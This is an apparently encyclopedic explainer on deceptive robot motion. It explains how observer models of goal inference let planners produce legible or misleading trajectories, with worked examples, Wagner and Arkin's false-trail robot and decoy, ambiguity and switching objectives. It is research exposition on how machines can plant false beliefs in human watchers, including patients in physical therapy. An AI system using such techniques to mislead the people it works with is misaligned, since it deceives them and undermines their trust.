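# Deceptive Robot Motion: How the Planning Behind Clear Movement Can Also Mislead

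## How people infer a robot's goal from its movement

Deceptive robot motion is movement that leads a person watching a robot to a wrong conclusion about where the robot is heading. It is a topic in motion planning, the part of robotics concerned with computing a path for a machine's body through space. It also draws on psychology, because a planner can reliably mislead people only if it includes some model of how they interpret movement. The work grew out of research meant to help people who share a room with a robot see early what it is about to do. For that purpose, roboticists modeled mathematically what a watcher concludes from a half-finished movement. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, used that mathematics to plan movements that mislead.

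In the researchers' example, a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles on a table, and a person sitting opposite has to name the bottle it will take as early as possible. The two bottles are the candidate goals, the places or objects that the watcher thinks the robot might be heading for. The bottle the arm will pick up is its true goal. The arm does not speak and has no eyes to follow, so the person can use only the path of the hand. The person can still make a sensible guess well before the hand arrives, because people assume that movement is efficient.

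### The principle of rational action

People infer goals from movement using what psychologists call the principle of rational action. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) states that a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal, given the physical constraints. In the simplest case, this means the shortest available path. Someone who knows the goal can therefore predict the movement, and someone who sees the movement can infer a goal that would make it sensible.

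Much of the evidence comes from infants. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues ran a habituation study, in which experimenters repeat a scene until an infant loses interest, then change it and treat longer looks as a sign of surprise. On a screen, a small circle repeatedly approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took a straight path, which they had never seen it do. Csibra and Gergely report the effect at nine months as well as twelve.

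Other studies find this expectation in younger infants. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes infants of six to eight months who looked longer at a needlessly roundabout reach than at an arm bending around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. According to *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, four-month-olds react to irrational action only when the scene contains a barrier, and it is unclear whether this sensitivity is innate or comes from early experience. *Perceptual teleology* notes that macaque monkeys also show surprise when an agent takes an unnecessarily long path to its goal.

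The principle may apply to robots because it requires so little of the thing that moves. Csibra and Gergely found similar results after removing every cue that the circle was alive or an agent. They also argue that an infant doesn't need to attribute wants or beliefs to the circle, only to relate the action, the end state and the obstacles to one another. If that is right, a person can infer a goal from a robot arm's path without holding any view on whether the arm has a mind. Infants watching circles are very different from adults watching machines, but a small amount of direct evidence is consistent with the principle. When Dragan and colleagues asked six volunteers to draw how a simple two-dimensional robot would normally travel to a goal, all six drew a straight line.

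Several studies in the same review suggest that infants of seven to twelve months may not see an action as goal-directed if it is inefficient. If adults respond similarly, a robot that wanders will not suggest any goal. To mislead people about its goal, it would have to take a path that looks efficient for reaching a different one.

### Predictable, legible and deceptive motion

Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible when it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early and correctly. People might call either kind "clear". A single path can be both predictable and legible when the possible goals are far apart, but not when they are two bottles close together.

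An example with invented distances shows why. The bottles stand 20 cm apart, and the hand starts 40 cm back from the midpoint between them, about 41 cm from each. The right-hand bottle is the true goal. An observer who knows this expects the hand to move straight to it, so the straight line is the predictable motion. An observer who does not know the goal learns little from that motion at first. A quarter of the way along, the hand could still turn for the left bottle and travel only 1.6 cm further than if it had gone there directly, which is too small a detour to rule out the left bottle.

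The hand could instead swing out to the right, away from the left bottle. The table compares this reach with some alternatives, using the hand's position halfway up the tabletop in each. The extra distance is the length of the whole path through that position minus the length of the direct path.

| Position of the hand halfway up the table | Extra distance if it ends at the right bottle (true goal) | Extra distance if it ends at the left bottle |
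|---|---|---|
| 5 cm to the right, on the straight line to the right bottle | 0 cm | 4.4 cm |
| 12 cm to the right, swinging away from the left bottle | 2.2 cm | 11.8 cm |
| In the middle, between the bottles | 1.1 cm | 1.1 cm |
| 12 cm to the left, swinging away from the right bottle | 11.8 cm | 2.2 cm |

The swing to the right adds about 2 cm to the reach and makes the left bottle look like a very unlikely goal, so the reach is legible. But someone who already knew the goal would not expect this movement, because the curve would seem pointless to them. Legibility and predictability differ because an observer who knows the goal uses it to predict the movement, while one who doesn't has to infer the goal from the movement.

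*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms that people with motor impairments steer by joystick while the arm infers what they want and helps. If the arm correctly infers that the user wants a tissue and takes the efficient path to it, that path may also lead towards a nearby cup. The user then cannot tell whether the arm has inferred the right goal, and keeps steering. Liu and colleagues made the arm favour directions that distinguish the tissue from the cup. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a physical arm, users understood the arm's inference better and put less effort into control. Legible motion usually reveals the robot's own goal, while here it reveals the arm's guess about the user's goal, but the watcher reasons in much the same way.

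Deceptive motion, as Dragan and colleagues define it, tricks the observer into believing that the robot is not moving towards its true goal. In the table, the hand that swings left and then crosses to the right bottle is deceptive. The left bottle is a decoy goal, one that the robot only appears to head for. This reach adds nearly 12 cm of travel, against about 2 cm for the legible one, because the hand first moves as if taking an efficient path to the left bottle and then has to cross to the other. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) distinguishes deception by motion from deception by signals on the basis of the trade-off between efficiency and deceptiveness. The extra distance depends on the layout and on how long the hand appears to head for the decoy.

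### Showing the false and hiding the real

The hand that travels up the middle is harder to classify because it gives the watcher no reason to favour either bottle. It hides the truth without suggesting a falsehood. In 1982, the deception theorist Barton Whaley made a general distinction between hiding the real and showing the false. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) describes methods of each for military planners. They can hide the real by masking it, repackaging it as something else or dazzling the enemy with confusion, and show the false by mimicking, inventing or decoying. Its historical example is a commander whose Southern opponents could not discern his objectives and therefore never established a fixed defensive position against him.

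Dragan and colleagues apply three of these terms to robot paths. Heading for the wrong bottle is decoying, keeping both bottles equally plausible is masking, and switching back and forth between them is closest to dazzling. Their formal definition fits decoying best, because a person who watches a hand travel up the middle may form no particular belief about its destination, rather than a false one. Their abstract, however, also counts hiding information as deception. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes the inverse of legibility as goal "obfuscation" or "privacy", terms that suit hiding better than lying. The difference affects how to measure success. A planner that hides its goal succeeds if the watcher is guessing at random, while one that signals a false goal succeeds if the watcher is confident and wrong.

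### Wagner and Arkin's false trail

Robots had misled other robots before Dragan and colleagues studied how the shape of a path can deceive. In 2010, Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* described a robot that hides from a pursuer by leaving a false trail. They used a definition from biology, in which deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. From this they derived two conditions for when a robot should deceive: its interests conflict with the other party's, and its own outcome depends on what the other party does.

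Their method uses an outcome matrix, a table of what each party gains or loses under every combination of actions. The hiding robot starts from the true table and computes a false one that would send the seeker to the wrong place. It then predicts how each false signal in a fixed list would change the seeker's expectations, and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to the false table.

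In the test with real robots, the hider had three places to hide, with coloured markers standing along the routes. Hider and seeker each drove to every place ten times beforehand and recorded which markers fell. From its records, the hider calculated, for example, a 94 per cent probability that a robot had gone to the centre if the red marker had fallen and the blue and green ones were still upright. To deceive the seeker, it drove towards one place, knocked over the markers associated with that place, and changed course once it was past them. The seeker then inspected the markers and searched the most likely place.

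The deception succeeded in 15 of 20 trials (75 per cent), but a seeker choosing at random among the three places would miss the hider two-thirds of the time. The hider's driving errors left the wrong pattern of markers in 7 trials, including all 5 failures. In two of those failures it missed the markers altogether, and in the other three it knocked over one that gave its position away. In the 13 trials where the trail came out as planned, the seeker went to the wrong place every time, which random guessing would produce about once in 200 attempts.

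Wagner and Arkin also ran simulations in which some seekers could detect heat, some sound, some visible tracks, and some nothing at all. The hider could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors before choosing its false signal. Its success rate rose from 78 per cent with no questions to 95 per cent with three. Against seekers without any sensors, the rate was about 66 per cent, the same as chance. A false signal, including a misleading reach towards a bottle, works only on an observer who can perceive it, so the deceiver gains from knowing its observer.

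Wagner and Arkin's hider set off towards a decoy goal, but the seeker relied on the pattern of fallen markers as evidence, not on the movement itself. The hider chose from a short list of patterns, and its exact path mattered only insofar as it hit the right markers. Dragan and colleagues place this kind of work at the symbolic level and present their own as a complement to it. A reaching hand, by contrast, can take any of a continuous range of paths, and the watcher's guess can change at every point along the way.

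### Why anyone wants deceptive motion

The most familiar reason for a robot to mislead people with its movement comes from sport. Squash, soccer and rugby players mislead opponents with their bodies, and a robot that couldn't do this would be a dull opponent. Dragan and colleagues cite earlier findings that deception makes games with robots more engaging. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) is about the routine in which a vendor keeps pulling the cone away from the customer. One trick is to move the cone along a large arc, which avoids a collision with the customer's hand and leaves the customer unsure where the cone will end up.

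Protecting a destination is a more serious use. In the game that *Deceptive Path Planning* analyses, an attacker approaches a fake goal so that the defender commits resources to the wrong place, while the defender plans for a possible trick. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, about Wagner and Arkin's work, also describes uses on the battlefield and in search and rescue, where a robot may need to calm a panicking victim. Dragan and colleagues cite earlier work on tricking patients into exerting more force during physical therapy. That use is less comfortable than the others because patient and therapist are supposed to be on the same side, and the same researchers found that deceptive motion can harm trust.

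A robot can also mislead people unintentionally. When it swerves around an obstacle, it may lean towards the wrong bottle for a second or two, and a person watching may draw the wrong conclusion about its goal. Dragan and colleagues note that a robot able to generate deceptive motion can also measure how deceptive an ordinary movement is, and so avoid misleading people by accident. This measurement requires a numerical prediction of what the watcher will infer at each moment, which a planner also needs to make a reach legible or misleading.

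## The observer model shared by clear and misleading motion

An observer model predicts which goal a person watching the robot will think it is heading for. It gives each candidate goal a probability, which changes as the robot moves. Dragan and colleagues took their model from earlier work on legible motion and did not need to change it, because the same formula can identify both the paths that help people guess the goal correctly and the paths that mislead them.

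### From a path to a probability

The model starts with a cost, a number that measures how inefficient a path is, and assumes that the observer expects the robot to keep it low. Length is the simplest cost. For each candidate goal G, the observer's belief after some movement is

P(G | path) ∝ exp(−C(path) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

- P(G | path) is the probability that the observer gives to G after watching the robot move from its start S to its current position Q.
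- C(path) is the cost of that movement.
- V_G(Q) is the lowest cost at which the robot could still reach G from Q.
- V_G(S) is the lowest cost at which it could have reached G from the start.
- P(G) is the prior, meaning how likely G seemed before the robot moved.

The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets, so its value shrinks quickly as a cost grows. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, the planner divides each goal's result by the sum of the results for all goals.

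The three costs combine as C(path) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S). This is the cost of the best route to G that begins with the movement seen so far, minus the cost of the best route to G overall. It is the size of the detour if G is the goal, the same extra distance that separated the two bottles in the reaching example. A goal that would make the movement a long detour gets a low probability, as the principle of rational action suggests.

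Subtracting V_G(S) keeps the observer from favouring a goal just because it is close to the start. Otherwise, a cup 10 cm from the hand would seem a far more likely goal than a bottle 50 cm away before the hand had moved. A robot that has not moved then counts as having made no detour towards any goal, so the observer's probabilities equal the priors.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive the formula from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs from evidence. Under this rule, the probability of a goal is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a robot heading there would make this movement. They define the probability of the movement as the share of all routes from S to G that begin with it, with each route weighted by its probability.

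That requires a probability for every route. An observer expects the lowest-cost route but would not be very surprised by one a centimetre longer, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the probability of a route fall exponentially with its cost. They also assume that the part already travelled and the part still to come contribute independently. Summing over every possible route directly is too hard, so they replace each sum with a fixed multiple of the term for its lowest-cost route. This approximation treats the cost as a quadratic function. The lowest costs V_G enter the formula through these terms.

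### The path so far cancels

The cost of the movement so far is the same number whichever goal the robot has. It multiplies every goal's result by the same factor, and dividing by the sum removes it. What remains is

P(G | path) = exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) P(G) / (the sum of the same expression over all candidate goals)

Of the path so far, only the start and the current position affect the observer's estimate of the goal. *Generating Legible Motion*, by Dragan and Srinivasa, leaves out the cost of the path so far in the equations it uses to improve a path step by step. Researchers who work on goal recognition, the general problem of inferring an agent's goal from its actions, use the same shortcut. In a version given in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019), the evidence about a goal is the cost of reaching it from the agent's last seen position minus the cost of reaching it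 from the start. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) credits this simpler difference to Masters and Sardiña.

The cancellation lets a planner score each position without keeping track of how the robot got there, but it is less convincing as psychology. A hand that sweeps left, hesitates and then arrives at a point on the right produces the same prediction as a hand that went there directly. The speed of the movement so far has no effect either, because it enters only through the term that cancels. Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that geometry is not everything, and they suggest that a better model could use pauses that express doubt.

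### A worked example

An invented layout shows how the formula behaves. All its numbers are fresh arithmetic, and none come from an experiment. A robot starts at (0, 0). The decoy goal A is at (−3, 4) and the true goal B at (3, 4), so each is 5 units from the start. Cost is path length, and the observer begins with no preference, which makes both priors 0.5. The two values of V_G(S) are equal and cancel too, leaving

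P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(V_B(Q) − V_A(Q)))

Suppose the robot has reached (2.5, 2). It is √4.25 ≈ 2.06 units from B and √34.25 ≈ 5.85 units from A, a difference of about 3.79. Since exp(−3.79) ≈ 0.023, the probability of B is 1/1.023 ≈ 0.98. The table gives the same calculation for four positions, all at the same height.

| Current position | Distance left to A | Distance left to B | Probability of B | Length of the route through this position to B | Longer than the direct route by |
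|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2), halfway along the straight line | 4.92 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 5.00 | 0% |
| (2.5, 2), swinging away from the decoy | 5.85 | 2.06 | 0.98 | 5.26 | 5% |
| (0, 2), in the middle | 3.61 | 3.61 | 0.50 | 5.61 | 12% |
| (−2.5, 2), swinging towards the decoy | 2.06 | 5.85 | 0.02 | 9.05 | 81% |

The probabilities at (2.5, 2) and (−2.5, 2) mirror each other exactly. At this height, the swing to the right raises the observer's confidence only from 0.92 to 0.98, but it makes a larger difference earlier in the motion. One unit up from the start, the probability of B is 0.74 on the straight line and 0.85 on the swinging path.

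Because of the cancellation, the formula ignores the route the robot took to its current position. In this layout, a robot could go to (−2.5, 2), making B look almost impossible, and then cross to (2.5, 2). It would have travelled 8.2 units instead of 3.2, but the formula would give B the same probability, 0.98, as if the robot had gone there directly.

### How much efficiency the observer expects

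These probabilities depend on the scale of the cost. If every unit of distance counts for half as much, the difference at (2.5, 2) falls from 3.79 to 1.90 and the probability of B drops from 0.98 to 0.87. The choice of unit matters for the same reason. Halfway along the direct reach to the right-hand bottle, switching to the left bottle would require a detour of 4.4 cm. The formula makes the right bottle 99 per cent likely if that detour is entered in centimetres, but only 51 per cent likely if it is entered in metres.

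The scale therefore represents how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Dragan and colleagues include it in the cost function, but other researchers give it its own symbol. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), which plans deceptive routes with a similar observer model, has a parameter for the level of inefficiency that the observer expects. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) uses the opposite convention, with larger values for agents that plan closer to the optimum. This number determines how convincing the planner predicts a swing of a given size will be. If it is wrong for the person watching, the planner may choose a feint so small that the person barely notices it.

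The cost function is also a guess about what the watcher expects. Dragan and Srinivasa use the robot's squared speed, added up over the movement, which makes a straight line at constant speed the best path. They asked online participants to imagine how a character would reach for one of two objects, then to rate how well a video matched what they had imagined. The direct reach matched better than a reach that swung away from the other object when the character was a dot on a screen or a human arm, but not when it was HERB, a two-armed mobile robot.

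In a follow-up, five people described how they would expect HERB to move, and each imagined a different path. One thought the hand was too big to go straight without knocking over the other object. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. Someone who already expects the arm to swing right for mechanical reasons should learn less from that swing than the formula predicts.

The model still did reasonably well at predicting which movements would let people recognise the goal quickly. In the same study, other participants stopped a video as soon as they knew the goal, with earlier correct answers scoring higher. They averaged 6.75 on the paths the model rated more legible and 5.73 on the direct ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation between people.

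The cost of a path also depends on where the watcher sits. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes a reach that swings sideways and is easy to read from across the table but much harder to read from beside the robot. To correct for this, the planner calculates the cost of the path as it appears in the watcher's field of view, and the robot then exaggerates in a different direction. A feint would presumably need the same change.

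### An observer who never suspects

The formula assigns probability only to the candidate goals, and for each one it assumes that the robot is trying to get there efficiently. It leaves out the possibility that the robot is heading for B but moving so as to suggest A. When the robot is at (−2.5, 2), an observer using the formula can only conclude that the goal is very probably A. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) calls the observer assumed in Masters and Sardiña's work on deceptive routes "naïve", and the word fits this one too.

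A little suspicion changes the result considerably. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot is deceptive, and assumes that a deceptive robot heading for one goal moves as an honest robot would towards the other. In the invented layout, the probability of B at (−2.5, 2) rises from 0.02 to 0.12. If the observer thinks deception is as likely as honesty, the probability is 0.5, and the movement provides no information about the goal.

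The model also cannot represent the possibility that the robot is heading for neither goal, which causes problems even for honest motion. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with two goals and the squared-speed cost, a path can always be made more legible under the model by bending it further away from the other goal, however absurd it looks. They expected real people to stop making the model's assumptions at some point, so they capped a path's total cost and tested different caps.

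In the main experiment, 297 people watched a dot move towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they felt sure which goal it was heading for. Their scores improved as the cap rose from 0, the straight line, to 40, then levelled off, although Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted a fall. The scores seem to have held steady because people who saw the most extreme paths either guessed at once or waited until the end, which hid any confusion in the middle.

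A second study with 90 people therefore showed everyone the first half of the movement. Those who saw the path with a cap of 320 were less confident in the right answer than those who saw the path with a cap of 40, and believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa treat the cap as the boundary of the region where the model can be trusted, and say it does not fix the model outside that region.

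A feint presumably has a similar limit. If it is too exaggerated, the observer may decide that the robot is broken or is trying to mislead them.

### Scoring a whole movement

The observer model gives a probability for each moment. To compare paths, a planner needs a single number for each one. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the movement and gives the early moments more weight:

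Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

Here T is the duration of the movement. The factor T − t is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, so the first half of the movement carries three-quarters of the weight.

For deceptive motion, Dragan and colleagues choose the path that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) dt

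The integral for deceptive motion contains the same probability as the one for legible motion, but the optimisation minimises it instead of maximising it, without the weighting. With two candidate goals, any probability the true goal loses goes to the decoy, so making the true goal look unlikely also makes the decoy look likely. Dragan's thesis calls this "the opposite of legibility" and says that with two goals it amounts to minimising the legibility score.

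Strictly, that holds only if legibility also weights every moment equally. Suppose the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.1 during the first half of a path and 0.9 during the second. This path and one with the halves reversed both have an unweighted average of 0.5, but their weighted legibility scores are 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. The 2015 objective treats early and late deception the same, while minimising weighted legibility would strongly favour early deception. Early deception is presumably more useful against an opponent who has to commit quickly, such as a goalkeeper facing a penalty.

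*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, whose planner has to deal with several observers at once, keeps the weighting on both sides. It defines illegibility by replacing the probability P of the true goal with 1 − P and leaving everything else in the legibility score as it was. Since P and 1 − P add up to 1 at every moment, so do the two scores:

Legibility + Illegibility = 1

The identity follows from the definitions, so it is not a finding about people. Anyone who computes how clear a movement is has also computed how unclear it is, even if nobody designed the movement to mislead. In a study for Dragan's thesis, 18 people worked alongside a robot arm, and in one condition its planner aimed only to reach the object without a collision. One participant said the robot "tricked me".

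An illegibility score does not distinguish hiding the goal from lying about it. A score of 0.5 could come from an observer who is undecided throughout, or from one who is nearly certain of the wrong goal for part of the movement and nearly certain of the right one for the rest. Scores from different scenes are also hard to compare. A legibility of exactly 1 would require the observer to be certain from the start, which is possible only with one candidate goal.

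### Where the mirror is imperfect

The formula is symmetric, but misleading the observer takes the robot more effort than being clear. In the invented layout, the path that makes the observer 98 per cent confident in the true goal is 5 per cent longer than the direct one, while the path that makes the observer equally confident in the decoy is 81 per cent longer. As with the two bottles, the misleading path is longer because the robot then has to cross back.

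Dragan and colleagues observe that, with two goals, deception takes more extra energy in scenes where legibility is easy. For example, if the goals in the layout are moved closer together, to (−1, 4) and (1, 4), the observer gives the true goal a probability of only 0.61 halfway along the direct path, down from 0.92, so being clear takes more work. A robot that goes all the way to the decoy before turning to the true goal now travels 49 per cent further than necessary, compared with 120 per cent in the original layout. The deception is also weaker, since the observer still gives the true goal a probability of 0.12 when the robot is at the decoy, compared with 0.002 in the original layout.

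A deceptive path must also end at the true goal, and by then the observer is almost certain of that goal. In the original layout, the probability of B is 0.998 when the robot arrives there, whatever path it took. The true goal becomes the more likely one as soon as the robot crosses the vertical line midway between the goals. On any path, the robot still has at least 3 units to travel from that line, which is three-fifths the length of the direct route. On the path through (−2.5, 2), the observer favours the decoy for the first 65 per cent of the distance and the true goal after that.

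*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* describes Masters and Sardiña's work on deceptive routes on maps. In their account, every path has a last deceptive point, even if it is only the starting point, and within some radius of the true goal it is no longer worth trying to deceive. Legible motion has no such limit, because the robot's destination and the belief it is trying to create agree throughout.

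A third candidate goal also breaks the symmetry, because the planner can then choose which of the other two goals becomes more likely as the true goal becomes less likely. If a goal C is added at (0, 4), between A and B, an observer who sees the robot at (0, 2) gives C a probability of 0.48 and A and B 0.26 each. With only A and B, the same position left the observer undecided. A path up the middle, which hid the goal when there were only two, now mildly misleads the observer towards C.

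The robot in this scene could use C as its decoy and travel 12 per cent further than necessary, leaving the observer's probability for the true goal at about 0.25. It could instead go through (−2.5, 2) and travel 81 per cent further, which would lower that probability to 0.02 and raise A's to 0.88. Legible motion involves no choice of decoy, although extra goals limit it too. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to an object in the middle of a row is the straight one, because any exaggeration would point to a neighbour. Dragan and colleagues argue that choosing a decoy gives the deceiver extra flexibility, since some goals allow more convincing paths than others, but in 2015 they had no quick way to find the best one.

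## Three ways to mislead: decoy, ambiguity and switching

The observer model predicts how misleading a given path will be, but not which misleading paths people would think of. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014) therefore looked at how people would deceive before building a planner. Their longer 2015 paper keeps that order and describes the drawings in detail.

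### What people draw when asked to deceive

Dragan and colleagues asked six novices and one senior animation designer to move a simple character across a screen. The character had no eyes or face, so it could deceive only by its path, which people drew by placing points. In the basic scene, two goals stood close together at the same distance from the start, so the direct path revealed little about which one was the true goal. Eight further scenes swapped the true goal, rescaled the picture, moved the goals farther away or farther apart, set one higher than the other, or put one in front of the other. Two more scenes had a third goal. For each scene, the novices first drew the path they would normally expect, then a deceptive one, and explained their strategy.

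Two people sorted the novices' deceptive paths in the two-goal scenes, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect).

| What the path does | Share of the novices' paths | Closest form of deception in Whaley's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Swings out towards the decoy goal, then turns to the true goal | 67% | Decoying (showing the false) |
| Suggests one goal, then the other, in alternation | 14% | Dazzling (hiding the real) |
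| Goes to the decoy goal by the ordinary route, then to the true goal | 7% | A variation on decoying |
| Keeps both goals equally likely for as long as possible | 5% | Masking (hiding the real) |

In the remaining paths, the robot did something else, such as moving as if it were broken. The paper later gives 69 per cent for the most common strategy, without explaining the difference.

The 2014 and 2015 papers call that strategy "exaggerating." "Decoy strategy" is a clearer name, because a legible reach is also exaggerated, but away from the other goals.

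These shares are rough, because six people drawing nine scenes produce only 54 paths, and 5 per cent of those is about three drawings. The novices also changed strategy from scene to scene, and their comments suggest that they did so to try something new rather than because they thought the scene called for it. The figures are therefore better evidence of which tricks come to mind most easily than of which one a person would rely on to win a game. The novices rated deceptive paths as harder to create than ordinary ones, but the printed test statistic (0.01) is incompatible with the reported significance level, so one of the two is presumably a misprint.

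The animator was more consistent. In the basic scene, his character moved sideways until it was lined up with the decoy, went straight for it, and turned to the true goal only when it had almost reached the decoy. He kept this plan when the scale, the distance or the true goal changed. When the goals were further apart, his character did not go as far towards the decoy, because he thought a smaller movement would be convincing enough. He also offered an alternative path that stayed ambiguous for most of the way, then went for the wrong goal, perhaps wavered between the two, and finally went to the right one. This path was more expressive, but he judged it less deceptive, since the observer would believe in the wrong goal for less time and with less confidence.

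Switching is hard to classify as showing or hiding. At any moment it suggests a definite goal, which is the wrong one about half the time, but its overall effect is confusion. The U.S. Naval Institute article illustrates dazzling with coded messages, which an enemy can recognise as code but cannot read. Someone watching a robot zigzag may likewise realise that it is hiding something, whereas a good decoy path gives them no reason to suspect this.

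### An objective for each strategy

To reproduce the strategies, Dragan and colleagues kept the observer model and changed only what the planner optimises. As before, P is the probability the model assigns to a goal, given the movement seen so far.

- Decoy: maximise ∫ P(decoy goal | path up to time t) dt
- Switching: maximise ∫ P(σ(t) | path up to time t) dt
- Ambiguous: minimise ∫ | P(true goal | path up to time t) − P(other goal | path up to time t) | dt

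In the switching objective, σ is a schedule that sets which goal to suggest at each moment. The default schedule divides the movement into quarters and suggests the decoy, the true goal, the decoy again and then the true goal. The mathematics doesn't determine how often or when to switch, so the person using the planner has to choose, and a different schedule gives a different path.

With a third candidate goal, maximising the decoy's probability is no longer equivalent to minimising the true goal's. Suppose the true goal has a probability of 0.2 and the other two share the remaining 0.8. Minimising the true goal's probability scores an even split of 0.4 each the same as 0.8 for one and 0 for the other, although only the uneven split gives the observer a definite false belief.

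*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* uses a cost that does distinguish them:

1 + P(true goal) − P(the most likely other goal)

The even split has a cost of 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the uneven one 1 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so minimising the cost favours building up a single decoy. With only two goals, the cost reduces to twice the true goal's probability, which recovers the 2015 objective. The decoy doesn't need to be chosen in advance, because the formula uses whichever wrong goal looks most likely at the time. Minimising this cost alone would not make the robot go to its true goal, so the planner also requires it to get there eventually.

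Ambiguity has a similar complication. The text of the 2015 paper describes the gap between the two most likely goals, but the formula compares the true goal with one other. In the earlier layout with a third goal C between A and B, an observer who saw the robot at (0, 2) gave A and B a probability of 0.26 each and C 0.48. The gap between A and B is zero, so that position would count as perfectly ambiguous even though C looks almost twice as likely as either. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* extends the objective by adding up the gaps between the true goal and every other goal, so C counts too. Dragan and colleagues also mention maximising the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all the goals are equally likely.

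Later planners still use the decoy and ambiguous strategies. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) applies both to a moving decoy goal and a fixed true goal. Its ambiguous agent follows the line of equal distance between the two goals, which shifts as the decoy moves, and then heads for the true goal. Its decoy agent keeps steering towards the moving decoy before it turns away.

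### Why the decoy strategy lowers the true goal's probability most

An ambiguous path cannot lower the true goal's probability below an even share, which is 0.5 with two goals. A switching path goes below that at times, but its schedule also makes it spend half the movement making the true goal look likely. A decoy path lowers the true goal's probability from the start until the robot has to turn back.

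The table uses the invented layout from the previous section, with the start at (0, 0), the decoy A at (−3, 4) and the true goal B at (3, 4), to give a sense of the sizes involved. It compares simple paths made of straight segments, with the robot moving at constant speed. These paths illustrate the strategies and are not the optimiser's own solutions.

| Path | Longer than the direct route by | Lowest probability of B on the way | Average probability of B over the movement |
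|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to B | 0% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Ambiguous: up the middle to (0, 4), then across to B | 40% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Switching: through (−1, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) to B | 100% | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Decoy: through (−2.5, 2) to B | 81% | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Decoy: all the way to A, then across to B | 120% | 0.002 | 0.34 |

Even the ambiguous path averages well above 0.5, because its final stretch reveals the robot's goal. The decoy path through (−2.5, 2) is shorter than the zigzag but misleads the observer more.

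Dragan and colleagues plotted the same probability along their own three paths and found it lowest for the decoy strategy. They suggest that this explains why so many novices chose it. The ranking is expected because, with two goals, the decoy objective is to make the average probability of the true goal as small as possible, so no other path can have a lower average if the planner solves the objective properly. The match with what people drew is more informative, as is the match with the animator's view that a confident false belief works better than doubt. Only the experiments can show whether the strategies fool watchers in this order.

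The decoy's advantage also depends on the number of goals. With ten equally likely goals, a perfectly ambiguous path would lower the probability the observer gives the true goal to 0.1, and a decoy path could lower it only slightly further. An ambiguous path may then be enough for a robot that only needs to stop people guessing its destination. A decoy would still be better if the aim were to send the observer to a particular wrong place.

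### Bending the efficient path

The optimiser starts with the efficient path, which in the simple scenes is the straight line to the true goal at constant speed. It stores this path as a fixed number of positions equally spaced in time, then improves it in small steps by following the functional gradient, which gives the direction to move each position to improve the objective fastest.

Dragan derives this gradient for legible motion in her thesis. Replacing the true goal with the decoy gives the version for a decoy path with two goals. The push on the position at time t is proportional to

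P(decoy goal) × P(true goal) × (slope of V_true − slope of V_decoy)

Here V_true and V_decoy are the lowest costs of reaching each goal from that position. The difference between their slopes points towards the decoy and away from the true goal. The product of the two probabilities sets the strength of the push. This product is 0.25 when the observer is undecided and about 0.02 when the observer is 98 per cent sure of either goal, so the optimiser bends the path most where the observer is still unsure.

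Moving every position by its own gradient could produce a jagged path, with one point pulled far out of line and its neighbours left behind. The optimiser avoids this by measuring the distance between two paths in a way that links each moment to those before and after it. In formula form, each step is

new path = old path − (1/η) A⁻¹ × gradient

where η controls the size of the step, the gradient is that of a quantity to be minimised, and the matrix A links neighbouring moments. Take a path with three movable points between a fixed start and a fixed goal. If the gradient pushes only the middle point, by one unit, then A⁻¹ moves the middle point by one unit and each neighbour by half a unit. If it pushes only the point nearest the start, the three points move by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Dragan compares the path to an elastic band, which follows along when someone pulls it at one place.

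To keep the robot from hitting things, the optimiser uses the obstacle penalty from CHOMP, an earlier trajectory optimiser that uses the same kind of gradient step. CHOMP tracks a set of points on the robot's body and penalises any that come within a chosen margin of an obstacle, more heavily the closer they get. It multiplies the penalty by the point's speed, so the robot cannot reduce the total by moving past obstacles faster. Dragan and colleagues set a limit on this penalty and correct any step that would exceed it. The optimiser then recalculates the observer's probabilities for the new path and repeats the process.

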